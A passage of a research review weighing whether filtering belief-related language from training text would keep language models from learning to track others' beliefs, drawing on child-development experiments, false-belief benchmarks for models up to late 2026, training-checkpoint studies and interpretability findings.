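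They also found that, among children who heard only simple sentences, those who already knew complements well learned the most. Perhaps children must first learn the construction, from any source, and can then learn about beliefs from simple sentences about mistakes. If the same is true of language models, partial filtering would be nearly useless, because a modest number of remaining complements could be enough for a model to learn the construction.

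Other kinds of training have also worked. *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* mentions preschoolers whose false-belief scores rose after they practiced verbs about knowledge and belief, which is some experimental evidence that vocabulary itself helps. In Mandarin, however, practice with common verbs of speaking helped, while practice with rarer mental verbs did not. In *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind*, Slaughter and Gopnik (1996) gave three-year-olds two weeks of tasks about what people want and can see, telling them whether their answers were right. These children improved more on false-belief tasks than a comparison group that had practiced a number task. So even if a filter removed every mention of belief, a model might still learn about beliefs from text about what people want and can see.

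### Complement training in autistic children

Autistic children usually pass false-belief tasks later than other children. *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* (Durrleman, Bentea and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which only 20 to 50 percent of them passed. Those who do pass may be reasoning through the tasks in words. If so, better grammar should help. An earlier pilot, *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing*, compared complement training with vocabulary training in autistic children aged 5 to 11. Only the children who practiced complements improved on false-belief tasks, but each group had just six children.

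In the larger study, 33 autistic children aged 5 to 14 and 20 typically developing children aged 3 to 6 used a tablet program for about four weeks. They watched short cartoons in which characters often said untrue things, and they chose a matching picture or repeated a sentence. The program used "says that" throughout and avoided mental verbs. The children answered 21 percent of the questions about false complements correctly before the training and more than 70 percent afterwards. Their false-belief scores rose too, including on a task with pictures and very little language. The autistic children had kept their gains when Durrleman and colleagues tested them again four to six weeks later.

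The study had no untrained comparison group, which makes the gains hard to interpret. Some of the improvement could come from taking similar tests twice, even though the items were new. And because the researchers admitted only children who scored below 70 percent, some would probably have scored higher the second time without training. The researchers also didn't check whether the children got on better with people in daily life. Still, the whole program took roughly four to eight hours, so if the gains are real, even a little similar material in post-training might undo a filter.

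### How parents talk

Most children learn about minds over years at home, not during a few weeks of training in a nursery. In a 2002 study by Ted Ruffman, Lance Slade and Elena Crowe, 82 mothers described pictures to their children on three occasions over a year. The more a mother mentioned mental states early on, the better her child later did at theory of mind, even after the researchers controlled for the child's age, language and earlier scores. Children's early scores did not predict how their mothers talked later, so the mothers were probably not adapting to children who already understood minds. But the study was correlational. Mothers who talk a lot about thoughts and feelings may also be more attentive in other ways, and they share genes with their children.

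*Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood* combines 93 studies of children aged three to seven and reports a modest association between parents' mental-state talk and children's false-belief understanding, which remains when researchers control for the children's verbal ability. The associations with number of siblings and with family income and education are similarly modest. *Differential Effects of the Home Language and Literacy Environment on Child Language* (Ebert, Lehrl and Weinert, 2020) describes another meta-analysis, which found that parents' talk about thinking and knowing, and talk that explained why someone thought something, best predicted children's understanding.

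Explanations like these tend to contain complements, so this evidence does not separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. A year-long study of 91 Australian children tried to separate them, and found that mothers' talk about mental states predicted false-belief understanding only through the children's own mastery of complements. That supports de Villiers and de Villiers, but the sample was small for the number of variables the researchers measured.

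*Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* raises a different objection, supporting the view that infants already understand beliefs. On that view, these correlations only reflect practice in using the concept. Language models have no such infancy, so they would have to get from text whatever babies already have.

### Books and fiction

Shared reading is associated with better false-belief understanding, but it is hard to attribute this to the stories themselves, because the way adults talk about them may also matter. In one study of four- and five-year-olds that Ebert and colleagues describe, children did better if their parents read with them often. They also did better if their mothers used more mental-state words while reading, even after accounting for how often they read together.

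In a correlational study, Ebert and colleagues followed 224 German children from the age of three. Those with more exposure to books at home did better on theory-of-mind tasks at five and a half, but their language skills a year earlier accounted for the connection. Books may therefore help mainly by improving children's language in general. Among children from poorer and less educated families, parents' talk about mental states also predicted theory of mind directly.

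Experiments also suggest that the talk matters. In 2014, Veronica Ornaghi and colleagues had seven- and eight-year-olds listen to the same stories. Some then discussed the characters' thoughts and feelings, while the others drew a picture. Those who had the discussion improved more at theory of mind. In a Chinese experiment with 46 children aged four and five, an adult told stories and explained either the characters' mental states or their behavior. Children who heard these explanations improved, and the researchers concluded that explaining behavior was enough to help. Filtering mental-state talk out of a model's training text would leave explanations of behavior in.

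Some larger-scale evidence comes from the preschool study by de Villiers and de Villiers, which was part of a trial that randomly assigned preschools to a richer curriculum, with many more books and, in some schools, lessons about emotions. At the end of the year, children in those schools answered an average of 9.3 of the 14 false-belief questions correctly, compared with 7.6 for children in ordinary classes. The difference probably reflects the curriculum, although only 43 children in the analysis came from ordinary classes. The study can't show which part of the curriculum mattered.

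The evidence that fiction helps adults understand minds is weaker. In 2013 David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Several larger studies failed to replicate this. In 2018 David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction had a small average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations. People who read a lot of fiction tend to score somewhat higher on such tests, but this may be because people who are interested in others read more novels. These studies don't test what filtering stories out of training text would do, because the adults in the experiments already understood minds. Nobody has studied how people turn out if they never hear a story.

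### Whether any single feature is necessary

The evidence does not show that any of the four is necessary. Children have improved after hearing "say", or just two names for one object, without practicing mental-state words. They have also improved through conversation without practicing complements. Cantonese-speaking children come to understand false beliefs even though their language hardly marks complements. Lohmann and Tomasello's complement group improved without the contrasting conversation, although the Catalan result makes this less certain. Most of the successful training programs did not depend on stories.

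But the training experiments don't show that any one of these features is sufficient by itself. Every experiment gave a few hours of extra language to children who had already heard years of ordinary talk, full of "think", "said that", arguments and bedtime stories. A child who improved after hearing about tomatoes that were really candles might have been drawing on all of it. A filter would take one kind of language out of a model's training text and leave the rest. For ethical reasons, no experiment has done this to hearing children.

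Even so, a narrow filter seems unlikely to work. If a developer removed all sentences with mental verbs, the training text would still contain reported speech, corrections and explanations of why people did things, and each of these has helped children understand minds in at least one experiment. A filter would probably have to target most of these sources to have much effect.

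## What theory-of-mind tests show about language models

A developer would have to test a filtered model to find out whether the filter had worked. The obvious tests are the false-belief tasks that psychologists designed for children, but researchers disagree about what it means when a language model passes one. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that much of the disagreement arises because asking whether a model has theory of mind can mean two things: whether it gives the same answers as people, or whether it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation.

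They compare this to multiplication. One program calculates 7 × 8, while another looks it up in a table. Both give the same answer to every problem in the table, but only the first can answer problems that are missing from it.

A test covers only a few situations, and a developer wants to know what the model will do in all the others. That depends on how the model reaches its answers, so the method matters for judging the risk of manipulation, even though a customer who falls for a trick is no better off if the model found it in a lookup table.

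### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported testing 11 language models on two kinds of false-belief story, one about a moved object and one about a container with a misleading label. GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in these models without anyone intending it, or the classic tests don't measure it. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

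Tomer Ullman, and separately Natalie Shapira and colleagues, found that small changes to the stories made models fail. Kosinski and Strachan had mainly compared models' answers with people's, while Ullman and Shapira were testing how the models reached their answers. Hu and colleagues therefore think both sides can be right. Ullman is one of Hu's co-authors, so their view is not neutral, but it fits the results.

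The best-known altered story involves a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the original, Sam has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside it, and reads the label, so she should think it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 and several other models got this right. In the altered story the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but the same models still answered that she would expect chocolate. Giving the same answer both times would be expected from a model that had only learned that people believe labels, not from one that worked out what Sam could see.

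The failure could have other explanations, though. A model might understand beliefs but not connect transparent plastic with being able to see inside. The wording could also mislead it. Readers expect a narrator to mention only what matters, so a careful description of a wrong label suggests that somebody is about to be fooled. In one of Shapira's stories, about a hard drive with the wrong label, the narrator calls the label confusing, although the character's boss tells her to ignore it. People also did worse on altered stories than on the originals when Strachan and colleagues tested them, although the models did even worse than people.

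### Whether GPT-4o has a causal model of minds

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to test the computation more directly. On their view, a person with a theory of mind predicts and explains what people do using the same set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions. A model with such a theory should make the same predictions when only the setting changes, and its explanations should agree with its predictions.

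In their first task, the researchers asked GPT-4o which of two containers a man called Jason would open. Jason stands next to a closed box in the corner of a room, and a covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. If he dislikes oranges, and thinks that the box holds only oranges and the basket holds apples, he should walk to the basket. Otherwise he should usually open the box, because it is closer. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents.

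Of several simple sets of rules, the one that best matched GPT-4o's answers weighed beliefs, desires and effort, as people are thought to do. The others ignored at least one of these. The nearby box is the right answer 85 percent of the time, which weakens this evidence, but a rule that always chose that box matched GPT-4o's answers less well than the full set did.

The second task had the same logic in a new setting, with waiting in place of walking. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Every case corresponds to one in the fruit task, so GPT-4o's answers to one task should predict its answers to the other. For predicted actions, the correlation was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When GPT-4o inferred beliefs and desires from an action, the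 correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o's predictions agreed with its explanations within each setting. Suppose GPT-4o reads that the visitor waited for the later film and infers that he likes romances. If it then reads about a visitor who likes romances and has the same beliefs about the films, it should predict that he will wait. GPT-4o was not reliably consistent in this way, and the researchers conclude that it has no single causal model linking mental states to action.

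That is good evidence that GPT-4o is inconsistent, but the researchers compared it with rules rather than with people, who may not be perfectly consistent either. It also isn't obvious that waiting an extra 85 minutes should put someone off exactly as much as walking 50 steps. The researchers tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They expected other language models to fail in the same way but didn't test any.

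Looking inside a model can reveal more about its computation than comparing its answers. Sahin and colleagues found that two open models used some of the same components for false beliefs and outdated photographs. They also gave the models short computer programs. Some programs copied a list, so the copy kept its old contents when the original changed. Others gave the list a second name, so both names led to the current contents. A component's effect on the program tasks correlated strongly with its effect on the belief stories (0.87).

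The researchers also took the internal signal that marks a photograph as outdated and added it while one of the models was processing a belief story. This shifted the model's answer slightly more than the signal from belief stories did, and the signal from programs had about three-quarters of the effect. In people, by contrast, the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. So on simple stories these models can match human answers with less specialized machinery. The experiment didn't test whether programs help train that machinery. If they do, filtering out social text would still leave another very large source of indirect evidence in the training data.

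### How a test can mislead

The classic stories are all over the internet, usually with the correct answers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says they are likely to be in most training data. A model may then remember the answer, or at least the plot. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem that they call "training away". Researchers publish a story that a commercial model gets wrong, the company uses it to update the model, and the score goes up. The model may have learned only the answer to that story. New stories don't solve this problem for long, because the company can train on those too. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend open models that stay fixed, like those that Trott and colleagues studied.

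A model can also get a new story right for the wrong reason. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. A tester can catch this with a second version in which the fork starts in the bedroom.

The shortcuts are harder to spot in questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This is worded as a fourth-order question, one with four layers of belief, but if all four people watched the last move together and know that the others saw it, the answer is just where the cake is. In the paper's check of the 120 fourth-order questions in an older test, Hi-ToM, only 2.5 percent required a separate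 event for each layer. In 85 percent, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question, such as where the object really was.

Trying to block every shortcut makes the stories longer, with more characters and stranger details, so a model that can reason about beliefs may still fail because it loses track of the plot. Scores also depend on which questions are included. *AwarenessBench* (2026) drops older theory-of-mind questions that GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-72B all answered correctly, because scores would otherwise bunch near the top. That makes sense for ranking new models, but a low score on the remaining questions is weak evidence of how a model would do on ordinary ones.

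### Scores in late 2026

The newest models do very well on simple false beliefs when they can reason step by step. A study by You and colleagues tested models on new stories in which every layer of belief depends on a different event. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 93 to 98 percent of the questions about one person's belief, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 76 percent. Scores were much lower when the models had to answer at once, and lower still with more layers of belief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without step-by-step reasoning. Its last two columns cover a wider set of questions, including easier ones that models can solve with a shortcut.

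| Model | One layer of belief | Four layers | Wider set, model writes its own answer | Wider set, model picks from seven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 32.5 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 17.0 | 34.2 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 14.5 | 36.2 | 30.0 |

Extended reasoning raised the average score on four-layer questions from 20 to about 60 percent. Twenty people who tried three of the stories correctly answered only 6.7 percent of the four-layer questions and 58.3 percent of the single-layer questions. The comparison is unfair to them because they could not reread the stories, but it does show that these questions are hard for anyone.

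In the last two columns, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34 percent with written answers and 92 percent on the same questions when it could choose from a list, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse with the list. Options allow a model to answer by elimination, so You and colleagues rely on the written answers. But the size of Claude's gain suggests that written answers can also miss much of what a model can work out. Part of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of who has seen or heard what. When the models only had to record this, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from their records, they averaged 70 percent on four layers without extended reasoning.

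In real conversations, a model has to use what others know to decide what to do, without being asked directly about their beliefs. Several newer tests measure this. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word without communicating. One copy plays a tailor, the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the surgeon will probably pick "scalpel", so the tailor should too. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time. Most of the other 13 models, all smaller, matched in the expected way in only 20 to 30 percent of such games.

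When neither player knew the other's profession, the best choice was "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in this case unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. Its lead should be interpreted cautiously because it had also written the ten scenarios, and Rocca and colleagues had no human players for comparison.

Older research suggested that models are better at reporting beliefs than at acting on them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give story characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of 600 tasks and was the only model to beat a group of 40 people, though its results varied more from one setting to another. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet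 4.5 did far better when the researchers turned the same problems into plain questions. GPT-5 did about equally well either way, so the gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them may be closing.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *EnactToM*, which tests teams of AI agents on household tasks. Each agent knows different things and can send only a few messages. On the hard set, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts, yet they correctly answered an average of 45 percent of the questions about what their teammates knew. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the researchers concentrated the hard set on tasks that recent models fail and required three successes for actions but not for answers. On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39 percent of tasks on average and answered only 27.5 percent of the belief questions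 correctly.

A model can succeed in a game without understanding its opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play an employee who can work or shirk while an employer, played by a program that adapted to the player, decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people did, and three older models earned less. Those three did better when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice before every move. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so it can't have improved by predicting the employer's choices correctly. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted better than people to opponents of different sophistication.

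Most of these tests concern only reasoning about beliefs. *Mind or Message?* (2026) comes closer to testing how well a model reads a particular partner, by studying agents that negotiate with each other. The agents' stated beliefs about their partners were right only 51.2 percent of the time, but agents could predict what their partners would say about them 72.5 percent of the time. The agents followed the conversation well but didn't learn much about what the other side was hiding.

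*LUDIUS* (2026) also tested the newest models, using everyday encounters between people and robots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall scores. Theory of mind had the second-lowest average of 15 skills, at 66.1 percent across six models, and individual models ranged from 26.7 to 86.7 percent. So the best current models can reason about simple beliefs, and often act on them, but their scores still depend heavily on the task and on how the tester asks.

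### Testing a filtered model

Hu and colleagues suggest training language models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then comparing how well the models reason about minds. This is close to the experiment a developer would need, but if the filtered model did much worse on stories like the one about John's book, there could be several explanations. The model may have lost the ability to work out what others believe. Or it may have lost only the format of the test, because the filter removed psychology textbooks full of such stories or made "think" so rare that the model has trouble with the question. In that case, it might still predict well what an uninformed customer will do. It may also have become worse at following any story, because the filter removed so much fiction and dialogue.

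A low score by itself fits all of these explanations, but they predict different results on other tasks.

| Control | Lost the ability to reason about beliefs | Lost only the test format | Worse at stories in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask where the book was first and where it is now | Mostly right | Mostly right | Often wrong |
| Use a story about an outdated photograph | Right, if the loss is specific to beliefs | Mostly right | Often wrong |
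| Present the problem as a conversation or game, without words like "think" | Often wrong | Mostly right | Often wrong |
| Show a few solved examples, then give new kinds of story | Little improvement | Clear improvement | Little improvement |
| Give a team task in which everyone knows everything | Succeeds | Succeeds | Often fails |

The last control comes from Juneja and colleagues, who rejected any household task that agents could not complete even with full information. Sahin and colleagues' findings complicate the photograph control. If a model uses the same components for beliefs, photographs and programs, a filter that damaged those components would lower all three scores. If the model still answered correctly about where the book was and is, but made mistakes about beliefs, photographs and copied lists, that would suggest it had lost a general ability to keep track of outdated information.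 Even if this loss made the model less manipulative, it would probably also make it worse at writing code.

The developer should also include the version in which John watches the move, to distinguish a model that always names the book's current location from one that guesses.

A model trained on the full text is a poor baseline for one trained on filtered text, because filtering leaves less text overall and less of certain kinds. A better baseline would be trained after removing the same amounts of novels, forum posts and news, chosen at random. Training each version several times would show how much scores vary by chance.

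A high score after filtering is also ambiguous, because the filter may have missed copies of the test stories, or the model may be relying on where people usually keep forks. To rule out these explanations, the developer could search the training text for the test stories, write new ones, and swap the locations in the stories.

The developer would need a separate test for whether the model can still infer what a particular person is like. A filtered model might fail every false-belief story and still recognize that the student asking about a boiler is young and unsure of the law. The developer could show the model posts by volunteers, have it guess each writer's age, knowledge and likely reaction to several replies, and compare the guesses with what the volunteers say about themselves.

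## When belief tracking appears during training

A test of a finished model can't show when the model began to track beliefs, or what it had to learn first. Researchers can find this out by testing checkpoints, which are copies that the developers of a few open models saved throughout pretraining. These models come from two families: OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and Pythia, an older family trained on much less text. If belief tracking appeared as soon as a model could form sentences, a filter would have little chance of preventing it. Three studies from 2026 suggest that it appears much later, and that small models hardly learn it.

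### One story in sixteen versions

All three studies use a set of passages that Sean Trott and others wrote for a 2023 experiment. In one passage, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. David comes back and wants to serve the wine. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to supply the next word.

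David didn't see the move, so the answer is "garage". In the true-belief version, he watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so the answer is "fridge". Half of the versions end with "David goes to get the wine from the", which requires the same prediction without mentioning his thoughts. The versions also differ in which place they mention first and which they mention last. With two options for each of these four features, every scenario has 16 versions, and the 12 scenarios make 192 passages.

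The researchers turn the probabilities that a model gives to the two places into a single score:

log-odds = log₂(probability of the original place / probability of the new place)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.08 and "fridge" a probability of 0.02, the ratio is 4 and the base-2 log-odds are 2. A positive number means the model gives the original place a higher probability, which is correct only if David missed the move. A model that always favored the wine's current place, or always the place mentioned last, would score 50 percent, no better than guessing.

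Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, searched OLMo 2's training data for the passages and did not find them, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain its scores. But the passages closely resemble the classic doll task, so a model could have learned the general pattern from other stories.

### Scores of finished models

Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models with up to about 32 billion parameters. They called a model sensitive if its log-odds shifted reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move, and 14 of the 41 met this standard. The standard is lenient because a model could favor "garage" in both versions of the wine story and still count as sensitive, as long as it favored "garage" less strongly when David had watched the move.

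By the stricter measure of accuracy, the average model scored 56.4 percent, only slightly better than guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5 percent. The 613 people who took the test, each reading a single passage, scored 82.7 percent. Rephrasing the passages as questions, which suits models that have learned to follow instructions, raised those models' average by less than three points and did not help the best ones.

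Size was the only property that reliably predicted accuracy. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher on average. The relationship was loose, though, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters beat models more than twice its size. In a separate check of seven more models, most with 70 billion parameters or slightly more, all were sensitive to what the character had seen, but none scored above 73.4 percent. All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, for which the leading companies don't publish checkpoints or training data.

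### "Thinks" as a hint

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models and found that the word "thinks" makes them more likely to favor the original place, whether or not the character saw the move. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this pattern, so the table converts their scores for OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining stage into the percentage of passages in which each model favored the original place.

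| Parameters | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 56 | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 81 | 54 | 10 |
| 32 billion | 98 | 65 | 83 | 25 |
| Correct answers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion model got 94 percent of the false-belief passages right, but it also favored the original place in 81 percent of the passages where the character had watched the move, so what the character saw made a difference of only 13 points. With "goes to get", the model got 54 percent of the false-belief passages right, but the difference was 44 points. Its answers depended more on what the character had seen, even though its false-belief score was lower. The 32-billion model showed the same pattern less strongly, and the verb hardly affected the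 smallest model, which could not do the task with either verb.

The likely explanation is how people use the verb. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store will usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", while "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone. A model trained on many such sentences could learn to expect a mistaken belief after "thinks", even in a story where the character has seen everything. Trott and colleagues found that people also expect a mistaken belief more often after "thinks". The verb affected people about as much as it affected the typical model, but what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models. So a learner could pick up what "thinks" suggests from word patterns alone, but these models had not learned to use what a character knows as fully as people do.

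Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether they could produce the effect of "thinks" without the word. They recorded the internal activity of the instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at the end of passages with "thinks" and otherwise identical passages with "goes to get", and calculated the average difference. When they tested a scenario, they computed this difference only from the other 11, so that it could not carry information about the answer. Then they added the difference while the model processed a "goes to get" passage, or subtracted it during a "thinks" passage.

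In the middle layers, where the method worked best, the results mostly followed the predictions. Adding the difference to "goes to get" passages improved the answers when the character had missed the move and made them worse when the character had seen it. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages did the reverse. Contrary to the predictions, adding it to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the answers slightly worse, perhaps because the model was already near its best there. The experiment shows that an internal signal causes the shift, but the signal may not be specific to the verb, because the two endings also differ in grammar and meaning. Only "David thinks the wine is in the" contains the kind of clause that some psychologists believe helps children understand beliefs, and it describes a state of mind rather than an action.

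Filtering out most sentences with "thinks" could therefore lower a model's score on the standard false-belief question just by removing the hint, so the passages without mental verbs are the better test of a filtered model.

### What models learn first

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 learned grammar much earlier in training than it began to score above chance on false beliefs, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The model passed 80 percent on a benchmark of 67 features of English grammar and meaning after only 0.05 percent of its training tokens, but did not rise above chance on false beliefs until it had processed 12.5 percent. An appendix to the paper gives a smaller gap, with grammar in place within 25 billion tokens and false-belief scores settling above chance after at least 300 billion.

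The 12.5 percent figure does not mark the point at which the model mastered the task. The appendix makes the comparison for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose grammar scores stayed high once they had risen but whose false-belief scores went up and down throughout training. At the end of pretraining, it completed only 56 percent of the false-belief passages correctly after "thinks" and 4 percent after "goes to get" (see the table above).

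*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) measured belief tracking in three sizes of OLMo 2 and four of Pythia during pretraining. All four Pythia models and the smallest OLMo 2 stayed around chance. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved toward the end of pretraining. In the statistical analysis, larger models did better only if they had also processed a lot of text. Trott and colleagues had earlier found no effect of the amount of text, but they had tested for separate effects of size and text, not for an interaction between them.

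Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both. The comparison between the families is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their training text differed in source as well as amount. The OLMo 2 models had 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens and the Pythia models 299 billion, but OLMo 2's collection may also have contained more stories and conversations, or better ones. The amount of text is still a plausible explanation, since Pythia's training stopped at almost exactly the point where OLMo 2 was only starting to do better than chance, according to the appendix figure. Checkpoints of a single OLMo 2 model are better evidence, because they were trained on text from the same collection. They still aren't equivalent to models trained on less text from the start, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as training nears its end.

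Part of the late improvement may not be belief tracking. Near the end of pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got better at false-belief passages with "goes to get" and worse at true-belief passages with "thinks". A general shift toward favoring the original place would produce both changes. Such a shift can't fully explain the results, because the finished model favored the original place much more often when the character had missed the move, but a rising false-belief curve still exaggerates what the model has learned.

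To track what David believes, a model presumably must first track where the wine was and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested this by adding a new last sentence to each passage, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" or "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to complete these sentences earlier than it learned to track beliefs, and it completed them more accurately. It did well on where the object had started, where it had ended up and who had moved it.

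When asked who had put the object in its original place, the model tended to name the person who moved it later, even when Rivière and colleagues worded the two questions almost identically. In the wine story, this would mean answering that Marta had put the wine in the garage. The model was also wrong about what Marta believed. She moved the wine, so she must know that it is in the fridge, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the" the model favored "garage". It was more likely to make this mistake when David had the false belief.

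A reader who understood the story would be unlikely to make these mistakes. The mistakes suggest that the model had learned to associate someone's absence with the old location, but did not reliably apply that association to the person who was absent. A model with this half-learned skill could not be relied on to track what each of two customers knows. But the newest models do far better on much harder stories, so the confusion may be a stage that larger models pass through.

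Models learn to report a belief much sooner when the text states it outright. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on language models. In one experiment, the prompt said that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it was in New Jersey. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model could report James's belief by step 2,000 of 143,000, less than 2 percent of the way through pretraining. It took longer to learn to answer questions about the real location without being misled by James's belief.

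The same Pythia model never scored above chance on the wine story and others like it, which required it to infer the belief from what the character saw. Reporting James's belief may require little more than finding the right sentence and copying a word from it. Reported beliefs appear in nearly every newspaper, and a model seems to need very little of that material to learn how to repeat them. A filter therefore has a good chance of delaying only the harder skill, inferring an unstated belief.

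### Changes in post-training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did better overall than models that had only been pretrained. The gain was largest where the pretrained models were weakest, on false-belief passages with "goes to get". Rivière and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose score on those passages rose markedly when it was trained to imitate sample answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its scores on passages with "thinks" hardly changed, and the verb still biased it toward the original place.

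The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 became clearly worse at true-belief passages after post-training. Among the 17 models, those with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse than the pretrained models on true-belief passages and on false-belief passages with "goes to get". This is surprising, given how much reasoning helps the newest models. The test may have put the reasoning-trained models at a disadvantage, because it scored the next word and left them no room to write out their reasoning.

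Post-training may have produced these gains by teaching the models something about beliefs, or by making them better at using what they had already learned. Neither study can show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who tested a filtered model straight after pretraining could underestimate how well the released version would track beliefs.

### How models keep track of who believes what

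Studying the inside of models is another way to judge what belief tracking depends on. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied three open models, mainly Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They gave the models stories in which one character fills an opaque container with a drink, such as beer, and another fills a different container with coffee. The model has to say what one of the characters believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character could not have seen it being filled.

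Prakash and colleagues found that the model tags each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. It stores each drink with the tags of its character and container. When a question names the second character and her container, the model uses their tags to determine that the answer is the second drink. It then looks back into the story to retrieve the name of that drink, coffee.

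They confirmed this by copying internal activity from one story into another. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". In the other story, the correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied activity from the middle layers for the other story into the original, the model answered "beer". This showed that the model was carrying the tag for "first drink" at that stage, and not yet the word "tea". When they copied activity from later layers, the model answered "tea".

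If the story says that one character can see what the other does, the model does a further lookup that adds the second character's actions to what the first one knows. This is the only step that concerns minds, and the others would be just as useful for a recipe, a sports report or a legal contract. Prakash and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a network of the same general type was trained on symbolic programs and learned to track which value belonged to which variable. It began with crude shortcuts and ended with a systematic method, although its training data contained no people.

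The other research on this question supports the same conclusion. Sahin and colleagues found the mismatch-tracking components, which also handle photographs and copied lists, in the middle layers, while components in later layers fetch the answer. When the researchers removed the signal that a character's belief was out of date, the later components switched from the object's old location to its current one. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the model first links objects to their values and later determines whether it answers from a belief or from reality. But Sahin and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so their work doesn't show when these components develop.

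Wang and colleagues, on the other hand, found a component in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that seemed specific to beliefs. Disabling it cut the model's accuracy at reporting James's belief from 86 to 34 percent. Accuracy about the real location only fell from 78 to 71 percent, and the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. The component might still be a general one for finding what a sentence says about a named person.

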